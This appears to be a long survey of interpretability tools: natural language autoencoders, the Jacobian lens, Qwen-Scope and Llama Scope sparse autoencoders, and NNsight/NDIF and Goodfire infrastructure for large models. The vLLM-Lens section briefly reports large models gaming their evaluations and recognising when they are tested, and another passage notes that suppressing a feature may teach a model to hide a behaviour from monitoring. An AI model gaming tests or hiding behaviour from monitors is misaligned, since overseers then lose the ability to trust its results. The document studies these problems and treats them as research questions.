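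Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning after the warm start took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Using the NLA is slow because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider about 10,000 tokens the practical limit for a transcript, and they say NLAs are too slow to monitor every token of a model in training.

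People outside Anthropic still trained their own natural language autoencoders. ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that variance explained rose from 53% to about 78% after 800 steps of reinforcement learning, close to the top of Anthropic's range. AlexWortega adapted Anthropic's code for a much smaller model in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*. In *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, anicka trained one verbalizer to read all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B by stating each activation's depth in the prompt. This removes the single-layer restriction that had affected the result of the auditing game.

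Andy Xu trained a smaller NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce the poetry planning. The NLA may have missed the plan, or a model that small may not plan its rhymes at all. Telling which would require looking for the plan with another method.

Lin and Chanin also used an NLA to label SAE features, which it wasn't trained to do. When they gave the verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation, it wrote passable explanations for some features. When they gave the reconstructor a feature's existing label, its output almost always matched the feature's direction very poorly. They say they don't know why the labelling sometimes works. If the method holds up in proper tests, it could make labels cheaper, because the verbalizer costs less to run than the large models that usually write them.

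The idea behind NLAs would probably have become public anyway. Fraser-Taliente invented the method in the Anthropic Fellows program, which also produced circuit-tracer. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, with its own verbalizer, reconstructor and warm start.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens doesn't write sentences, so it can't invent a quotation. It estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer ℓ:

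J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative measures how much a slight change to the activation at token t in layer ℓ changes the final layer's activation at token t′. J_ℓ averages this derivative over a thousand prompts, every token t in them, and every t′ from t onward. For example, suppose raising the first number in the activation at layer ℓ by 0.01 raises the second number in the final layer's activation by 0.012 in one context and by 0.008 in another. The derivatives are 1.2 and 0.8, so the corresponding entry of J_ℓ is their average, 1.

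To read an activation h_ℓ, the program computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Multiplying by J_ℓ replaces the remaining layers with their average effect. The norm step rescales the result, W_U holds the output vectors that give each token its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one prompt. It also means the lens does not capture anything the later layers do differently on a particular prompt.

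The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and applies the output vectors to the middle layer directly. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. Suppose the output vector for "the" is (1, 0) and the one for "spider" is (0, 1), but in a middle layer the model uses the first number for spiders, and later layers swap the two numbers. For the activation (3, 1), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. The Jacobian lens first turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so "spider" scores 3 and gets a probability of 88%. (This leaves out the norm step.)

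### The spider example

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on this representation by exchanging it for "ant". Each token has a direction in each layer, computed from J_ℓ and W_U. The swap exchanges the amounts of the spider and ant directions in an activation and changes nothing else, so 5 units of spider and 1 of ant become 1 of spider and 5 of ant. When they applied this swap at every token, Sonnet answered "6". Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

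In Sonnet, swapping the middle step (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first finds the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the spider direction already contained some "8", and swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, repeats the reading part of the experiment on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, when the model was already close to an answer, and "eight" followed at layer 29. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful, though less reliable in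 earlier layers. They compared both lenses with the tuned lens, which learns a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens tended to skip the middle step and show the answer, because it learns what usually follows from an activation.

### What the lens leaves out

The tokens the lens finds typically account for less than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small part is especially important when a model reports or reasons about something. They split the representations of concepts into the part the lens can express and the rest, then used each part to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The expressible part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

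A model can use a piece of information in ways that changing it through the lens doesn't affect. In one test, a model was given a passage in Spanish, and the lens was used to swap "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. A safety researcher who removes a concept with the lens therefore can't assume that the model has stopped using it.

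The lens's output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and *J-Space* notes that tokens can be fragments, near-duplicates or words with several meanings. This may explain some failed swaps. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, the model gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its directions for them may not match the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens is incomplete and propose extensions for longer words and phrases.

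Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the paper publicly. The reviewer found the evidence for stored intermediate steps strong, but saw the lens as only one rough way to reach them. The reviewer expected it to miss some concepts and falsely report others, and recommended it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Errors in a direction matter more when an experiment uses that direction to change the model, because the change includes the error. The reviewer also doubted some results on test awareness, because suppressing a word such as "fake" can stop the model from writing it, and that alone may change what the model does next. The case that the lens detects such awareness rests partly on its agreement with NLAs, which have no ground truth to check against.

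The same reviewer had worried that answers like "Paris" might be little more than a general "Frenchness" plus a direction for capital cities, with no real middle step. Anthropic's researchers answered with the comparison of swap depths, and the reviewer accepted it. But in the reviewer's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step on some prompts. The two-step account may therefore hold for only some questions and models.

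The paper drew the most attention for its claim that the lens reveals something like the "global workspace" described in a theory of consciousness, but neither the paper nor *J-Space* concludes that Claude has subjective experiences.

### Uptake of the lens

Anthropic released the code for fitting a lens, and the lens spread faster than NLAs because it takes much less compute to make. It needs no labels or training, only derivatives from a set of ordinary prompts. The paper used a thousand prompts, but ten gave nearly as good a lens. The reviewer's team used 25 for its replication, and with four it fitted a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. That is about 8 GPU-hours for a whole set of layers, while an NLA took 576 for one layer of a much smaller model.

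On 10 July, four days after the launch, Neuronpedia was offering fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and asking for contributions from other model families. In Neuronpedia's version of the spider question, a Qwen model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens ranked "spiders" first. On 15 October, Neuronpedia announced an improved version, the J++ Lens.

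## Alibaba's Qwen-Scope and Fudan University's OpenMOSS

Anthropic's public tools run on other companies' open models, including several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 30 April 2026, Alibaba released its own tools for Qwen models, a suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) called Qwen-Scope. Alibaba presents the suite mainly as an aid to building better models. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, had released a similar suite for an American model in 2024.

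### What Qwen-Scope contains

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. Each group has one SAE for every layer of a model, making 544 in total.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Features per SAE | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
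| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |

The SAEs use the TopK rule and cover only the residual stream. All are for base models except those for Qwen3.5-27B, a chat model. According to Alibaba Cloud, they were trained on 0.5 billion tokens of the models' own pretraining data, about a sixteenth as many tokens as most Gemma Scope SAEs. Alibaba keeps that data private, so nobody else can repeat the training exactly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers an alternative for the chat versions of Qwen3. Its SAEs were trained on public web text and also cover the attention and MLP outputs.

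Deng and colleagues left out extremely large activations, which occurred mostly on the first token of a text in the two dense Qwen3 models. Delisle and Tan, who tested six of the SAEs on Qwen3-8B, noted that Deng and colleagues give no exact cut-off. Anyone measuring reconstruction on the same terms has to guess it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The experts add their outputs to an ordinary residual stream, so the SAE's equations stay the same. But this 30B model's residual stream is no wider than the 1.7B model's. Deng and colleagues added SAEs with 64 features per dimension, instead of 16, to capture finer distinctions. Across all 48 layers, these SAEs have a total of nearly 26 billion parameters, almost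 as many as the model itself.

The wider SAEs also have twice as many active features, so it is hard to tell how much the extra width helps. SAEs of both widths take only the residual stream as input and therefore don't show which experts handled a token.

### Steering and redundant tests

To find a feature for steering, Deng and colleagues either compare the features' average activity on texts with and without some property, or rank the features by their strength on a faulty answer. They used the second method when a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and found a feature for the Chinese language. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. In another demonstration, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a literary style. Each demonstration is a single example, and Deng and colleagues report no success rate and no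 comparison with simply telling the model to answer in English.

The suite's second use is to find tests that ask for the same thing many times. If most questions in a benchmark activate the same features, a developer can perhaps rank its models with fewer questions. Deng and colleagues define

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F,

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features they activate, and cₙ is the average share of those features that n randomly chosen questions activate. Suppose a benchmark has three questions with two features each. If all three activate the same two features, every c is 1 and the redundancy is 3/2 = 1.5. If no two questions share a feature, the c values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the redundancy is 2/6, or about 0.33.

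Deng and colleagues compared this with a direct measure of how well random subsets of a benchmark preserve its ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. The feature measure takes much less computation because it needs one model's activations instead of 26 models' answers. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so size alone may explain part of the agreement. The researchers mention exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions but low redundancy. They did not test size or the overlap in wording between questions as a baseline.

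Deng and colleagues also compared the features that different benchmarks activate. The competition problems in MATH activate 63% of the features that the school problems in GSM8K activate, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The researchers conclude that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That seems too confident, because MATH leaves 37% of GSM8K's features uncovered.

### Classifying and writing training data

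The third use starts with a detector for toxic text. For each feature, Deng and colleagues calculate

Δ = share of toxic texts where it fires − share of clean texts where it fires.

A feature that fires in 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones has a Δ of 0.75. The detector takes the few features with the highest Δ in a layer and flags a text if any of them fires on any token. With 4,000 labelled English examples to choose the features, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On the test set of 500 toxic and 500 clean texts, catching 450 and wrongly flagging 50 would give 0.90.)

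Using a tenth of the examples gave about 99% of the performance with all of them. Features chosen in English also worked in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Deng and colleagues recommend the method over training a separate classifier, but they report no scores for a trained classifier or for matching against a list of offensive words. The results show that the features carry the information needed for classification, but a simpler method might do just as well.

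The same idea can guide the writing of new safety examples for training. The researchers first look for safety-related features that the existing examples never activate. A language model then writes requests and answers from the descriptions of those features, and the program keeps a request only if it activates the intended feature. The kept examples covered 99.74% of the target features, which is unsurprising given how they were selected. What the examples did to Qwen3-8B is more informative:

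| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 ordinary synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 written from features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The good baselines here show that the whole gain in accuracy came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, while harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. Users would notice the improvement, but it did not make the model harder to misuse. Alibaba Cloud says in its announcement that the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient, which probably refers to the comparison between 8,000 and 120,000 examples. That claim calls for some caution, because 40,000 real examples gave lower accuracy (70.25%) than 8,000 did.

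### Features as training signals

Steering has to continue for as long as the model runs. To fix language mixing permanently, Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss in finetuning:

L = L_text + λ · Σ ReLU(v − α).

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The sum covers the features for the unwanted language, v is a feature's raw value on a text in another language, and α is its average there. A Chinese feature that averages −1 on English text adds 3 to the sum if it rises to 2, and nothing if it falls to −1.5. The researchers had seen the raw value climb over several tokens before a model switched to Chinese, so the term penalises the build-up as well as the switch.

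On Qwen3-1.7B, with 210,000 training examples, this reduced the share of answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. For comparison, a method using reinforcement learning reached 0.66% and one using a penalty reached 0.53%. The advantage nearly disappeared on Qwen3-8B, where the new term reduced the share from 0.96% to 0.66% and both other methods reached 0.70%. Effects on general ability were mixed. In a smaller run on the 8B model, scores fell by about 2 points on the knowledge test MMLU and rose by 2.4 on the coding test HumanEval.

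Endless repetition needed a different approach, because the features behind it also fire when repetition is appropriate, such as when a model restates a user's question. Suppressing them in training could damage the model's ability to do this. Reinforcement learning can penalise endless repetition only when it occurs, which is rare. So for each question, the researchers let the model write all but one of its answers normally and steered the remaining one into repeating itself. Repetition then fell much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning on all three models they tried. They didn't compare this with an easier way of making bad examples, such as pasting the same sentence many times.

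An earlier attempt to steer the model toward better answers failed. Steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent. This limits how directly the suite can improve a model's abilities, at least with these methods.

### Improving products and understanding models

Alibaba Cloud says interpretability may be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". A company that believes this largely avoids the free-rider problem, because better training data and fewer faulty answers alone may repay the cost of the SAEs. Every SAE in the release is for a Qwen model, which also fits the hypothesis that developers promote their own open models.

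Goodfire has a similar incentive. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says that the SAEs Goodfire gives away also power Ember, its service for inspecting and controlling models. Tools like these have a source of funding that doesn't depend on charitable donors, and a researcher studying deception can use the same weights as an engineer fixing language mixing. Commercial use may also expose bad features sooner, because a feature that doesn't match its label won't help the engineer.

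The opposing view is that such tools speed up the development of more capable models, and that the company's needs determine which problems get attention. Deng and colleagues give detailed results for language mixing, repetition and cheaper benchmarks, but mention deception and hidden objectives only as directions for future work. Steering can weaken a model's refusals as easily as it removes stray Chinese text, and the researchers acknowledge that interpretability research lacks sufficient safeguards against misuse.

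Training a model to suppress a feature also risks teaching it to represent the behaviour differently instead of dropping it, and the feature would then no longer work as a warning. This is easy to check for language mixing by counting the Chinese words in the answers, but there may be nothing comparable to count for deception.

So far, the evidence for a large effect on capability is weak. Fewer than 1% of answers mixed languages to begin with, and some benchmark scores rose while others fell. The evidence for a safety benefit is just as limited, because the safety data mainly reduced needless refusals. The stronger argument for the release is that it gives outsiders SAEs for every layer of seven widely available models, including two mixture-of-experts models, so they can study questions that Alibaba had no commercial reason to pursue.

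### What the licence allows

Alibaba's Qwen team releases its SAEs under stricter terms than at least one of the models they help interpret. Qwen3.5-9B is under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. The SAEs' model card lists a licence called "qwen" and adds a warning.

The licence's name matches Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which the company used for an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B. If the same terms apply, anyone may use, change and redistribute the SAEs for free, even commercially. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users needs a separate licence. Anyone who uses the material to improve a model and then distributes that model must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Chinese law governs the agreement, and courts in Hangzhou have sole jurisdiction.

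The card's warning forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also forbids using them to produce harmful content, such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary material, that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values". Violators lose their permission automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on what the warning means.

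Read literally, the first prohibition could cover a company that suppresses a feature in a commercial product, although Alibaba advertises almost exactly that use. It is also unclear whether a safety tester may steer a model into writing violent text to see if a filter catches it. Alibaba may never enforce either prohibition against such users, but a cautious university or company lawyer would worry less about Gemma Scope, whose licence requires little more than credit. Because the prohibitions let Alibaba exclude users, they also make its SAEs a less pure public good.

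### OpenMOSS from Llama Scope to Qwen

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. These cover the residual stream, attention output, MLP output and MLP computation in all 32 layers, with one version of about 32,000 features and another of about 128,000 for each. The group wanted to spare other researchers from training the same tools again. Unlike Google and Alibaba, it used a public dataset, SlimPajama, for training.

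He and colleagues trained the SAEs with TopK, which keeps the k strongest features on each token, and then converted them to JumpReLU, which keeps every feature above a threshold. TopK can switch off a strong feature because others are stronger. Suppose k is 2 and the feature values are 5, 4 and 3 on one token and 5, 1 and 0.5 on another. TopK drops the 3 and keeps the 1. A threshold of 2 keeps three features on the first token and one on the second, an average of two. He and colleagues set a single threshold so that the average number of active features per token over the training data matched k.

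OpenMOSS has since moved to Alibaba's models. Its Llama Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates to April 2026, is for a Qwen model despite its name. The release includes the attention units that people can use in attribution graphs. According to *Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention)*, the group's training framework now handles cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders as well as SAEs. OpenMOSS lists the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Fudan and Mosi as its backers.

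Other Chinese developers of leading open models, such as DeepSeek, seem not to have released anything similar. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares its own SAEs with popular open suites, including those from Alibaba, OpenMOSS and Google DeepMind, but none from any other Chinese company. Such a list could easily miss smaller releases.

### Exchange between Chinese and American groups

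Both Chinese suites depend on methods and software from abroad. The TopK design came from OpenAI's work on SAEs, as did the extra loss term that Alibaba used to keep features from becoming inactive. In *OpenMoss Language Model Sparse Autoencoders*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2024) credit the project that became SAELens with inspiring much of their training pipeline. They also rely heavily on TransformerLens, another open-source interpretability library.

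Researchers elsewhere have in turn built tools for Chinese models. For example, Hanna and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's circuit-tracer, built transcoders for Qwen3, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them.

The clearest use of the Chinese suites outside China is at Decode Research. Its *qwen3.5-27b* lists Alibaba's SAEs for loading in SAELens. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* lets people browse the features but not test their own text on them. To steer with the features, people need their own hardware or the demonstration Qwen hosts on Hugging Face. One model page showed 168 downloads in a month for Qwen's SAEs for the 2B model, a modest number, though some users may have got their copies elsewhere.

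American frontier laboratories show little sign of using the Chinese suites in their own research. They have less need for these suites because an SAE trained on Qwen can't be used to interpret Claude or Gemini. Goodfire trained its own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Llama Scope covers.

Qwen-Scope may also become outdated quickly. It doesn't cover Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's newer models, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks third among open-weight models. An outside developer has already trained SAEs on programming text for all 64 of that model's layers and published them as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. The developer wanted features for training a small draft model, which speeds up a large model by predicting its next tokens.

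## Access to the internals of very large models

The largest model that Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion parameters, and the largest in Gemma Scope 2 has 27 billion. Some open-weight models are more than ten times the size of either. Anyone can download their weights for free, but researchers have to run a model to get its activations, and running models this large takes several expensive GPUs.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up

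405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB. Holding the weights alone requires six of Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory each. DeltaAI, an American academic cluster, has four H100s per machine with 96 GB each, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*, so the model would need at least nine GPUs in three machines there. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the total to 405 GB, and *Meta Llama 3.1 405B Instruct FP8 multinode server* describes such a setup on four H200s. But rounding the parameters changes the activations slightly, so a finding from the compressed model may not hold exactly for the original.

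Large models matter to safety researchers because some behaviour may appear only at that size. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a tool for such models, cites research from 2026 that found a 750-billion-parameter model gaming its evaluations and a trillion-parameter model recognising when it was being evaluated. The research found neither behaviour in smaller models.

Most interpretability research has used much smaller models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and noted the largest model in each. In 2019 and 2020, the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

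Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and hardware are part of the reason researchers chose small models, since better open models were available by then. That is plausible, but researchers also choose small models because they are easier to understand. All 184 papers came from the citations of a single review, which may have favoured work on small models.

### How NNsight runs an experiment remotely

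The same group, based at Northeastern University in Boston, built NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to close this gap. NNsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing a model's activations. NDIF is a service that runs NNsight experiments on large models it has already loaded.

In the version the paper describes, a researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code inside a marked block. NNsight records the code as an intervention graph instead of running it immediately. The graph lists which activations to read, what calculations to do with them and where in the model to put the results. It is small enough to send over the internet, while the model stays on the server.

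One of the paper's examples uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The two prompts are "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". In an early layer, the code replaces the activation on the last token of "Louvre" with the one on the last token of "Colosseum". Llama 3.1 8B then completes the second prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris", which suggests that the copied activation carries the information about the city. The graph for this experiment needs only a read, a write and an instruction to save the output. The server runs the model up to the chosen layer, makes the copy, runs the remaining layers and sends back the output.

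The same code runs on the researcher's own computer, and adding "remote=True" sends it to NDIF. A student can therefore get an experiment working on a small model at home before trying it on a model with 405 billion parameters.

An experiment can't use an activation from a late layer to change an earlier one in the same run, because the model has already computed the earlier layer. Doing this takes two runs. NNsight can send several runs as a single request and keep the intermediate values on the server. It can also train a small network there. One code example trains a linear map to predict one layer of Llama 3.1 405B from the layer before it, and returns only the trained map and the training loss.

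Recording experiments as graphs also makes it safer to share a model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code on a model, so each user needs a separate copy. NDIF's users share one copy, and their changes last only for their own run.

NNsight has since moved away from the paper's design. NDIF (2025) announced in June that version 0.5 could run any code inside the block and was easier to debug. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had considered arbitrary code unsafe on a shared model, so NDIF presumably needed another way to keep users from interfering with each other.

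### Speed and waiting times

To measure what remote execution costs, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations for a batch of 32 prompts on Meta's OPT models. They did this on a machine with H100s and then through NDIF. The times are in seconds:

| Model size | Own machine, loading | Own machine, patching | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
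| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

*NNsight and NDIF* claims faster runtimes for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but the patching itself was slower through NDIF at every size. All the time saved came from not having to load the model. For the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start but adds 0.85 seconds to each batch, so a researcher who has a machine that can run the model would finish sooner on that machine if the job had 28 batches or more.

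NDIF had a clearer advantage over Petals, a system in which volunteers each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changes the activations on the server, while Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer and back.

These tests didn't include time spent waiting for other users' requests. In a separate test with up to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The server handled one request at a time. Each request had at most 24 tokens and asked for one layer's output, so long experiments could make waits much longer. The team planned to process several users' requests in the same batch, as commercial services do.

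### NDIF's funding, models and users

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF and announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for the project. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6,191,643, according to HigherGov's copy of the award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028.

The computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each, an older and smaller GPU. It describes Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Hot models probably stay in memory, while the service loads warm ones when someone needs them.

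The hardware would explain the difference. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, enough for Llama 405B at two bytes per parameter or DeepSeek R1 at one byte, but not for both, which would need 1,481 GB. Someone who requests a warm model may therefore have to wait for it to load, and may displace a model that another researcher was using.

In September 2025, NDIF invited researchers to join a pilot for loading other models on request. It planned to let users eventually run any model from Hugging Face, including checkpoints saved during training, which would help people study how a model's internals develop. A month later it opened a public beta of Workbench, a website where people can explore a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code.

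Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the NSF-funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Users also need a model developer's permission if the developer requires it. Researchers elsewhere can use NNsight on their own hardware or set up a similar service, since the server code is also public.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used its service or the NNsight library, and over 1,200 members in its online forum. Those figures don't show how many people use the shared computers or how long they wait. Other projects have also adopted NNsight. For example, the circuit-tracer library has an NNsight backend. Neuronpedia, however, built its own interp-engine for the models behind its website.

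### Goodfire's run on a trillion-parameter model

NDIF is designed for many small experiments. Training an SAE on a very large model requires billions of activations, and Goodfire built its own system to collect them. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

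At 100 tokens per second, this would have taken almost a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models quickly. It used existing texts, so the model could process many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. Ten machines finished the job in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler program on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

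Programs like SGLang weren't built to save activations. The main difficulty was getting the activations off the GPUs without pausing the model. Goodfire's version first copies each activation to a reserved area of the GPU's memory, which is fast, and the model keeps running. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory, and another compresses it and writes it to disk.

The activations also have to stay matched to their tokens. SGLang joins unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into pieces to keep the GPUs busy. Goodfire's program attaches a record to each batch and uses it to put every text back together. Without this step, an SAE's feature pages could show the wrong words for a feature, with no visible sign of an error.

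The model is also split across eight GPUs, so each one computes only part of each layer. Goodfire reads the activation just after the GPUs combine their results, when each GPU has all of it.

The compressed activations took up about 33 TB. Goodfire used them to train an SAE, then used the SAE's features to steer the model during its reasoning, before it wrote its answer. The company gives examples of this steering but doesn't report how often it works or how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. The SAE also covers only one layer, so researchers can see much less with it than with a suite like Gemma Scope. Each additional layer would need roughly another 33 TB.

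Goodfire published the design in enough detail for a skilled engineer to build something similar. It didn't announce a release of the modified program, the activations or the SAE, so outsiders can't check the features. However, it has given away SAEs for the smaller Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The account of the Kimi run ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, which fits the recruitment hypothesis.

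### Cost and control

Goodfire's run used 80 GPUs for six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. That is less computing than Anthropic needed for the reinforcement learning of one natural language autoencoder. Most university groups don't have access to 80 connected GPUs at once or engineers who can modify a program like SGLang. Goodfire probably spent far more on its engineers' salaries than on the GPUs.

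The same job would take NDIF's one H200 machine two and a half days at Goodfire's speed, and nobody else could use the machine during that time. Sending the 33 TB of activations to the researcher would take more than six days at about 60 MB per second, the speed of the network in the Petals test. A remote user would do better to train the SAE on the server, but that would occupy the machine for longer.

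vLLM-Lens offers a cheaper way to do the engineering. It is a free add-on for vLLM, available under the MIT licence from a UK government GitHub account, and it handles models spread over several machines. In one test, it applied three lie-detection probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. With the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on four machines, this took under four and a half minutes.

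On a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was about ten times as fast as NNsight's version for vLLM, although *vLLM-Lens* reports that a newer version of NNsight matched its speed in a provisional test. vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to study attention heads would need NNsight or another library. The user also has to pay for the GPUs.

For researchers without a budget, NDIF remains the more useful option, but it depends on a grant that ends in April 2028. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) includes NDIF among the projects of a national AI computing programme, which NSF wants to turn from a pilot into a permanent resource. That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit NSF to keep funding NDIF. If the money ran out, NNsight would still work, but users without GPUs would lose access to the large models. Goodfire's system depends on the company's finances and plans, but losing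 it would affect outsiders less because they never had access to it.

The two also differ in who decides what to study. Goodfire's staff chose the model, the layer and the texts for the Kimi run. NDIF's users design their own experiments, but they can study only the models NDIF hosts. A board advises on the service's general direction, and NDIF lists its eleven members as all working at universities or their computing centres. NDIF's staff also have some influence over which models it hosts. In February 2025, NDIF added two smaller DeepSeek R1 models to support ARBOR, a project on reasoning models that NDIF director David Bau's laboratory had helped to start. Anyone with access could use them, including for unrelated research.

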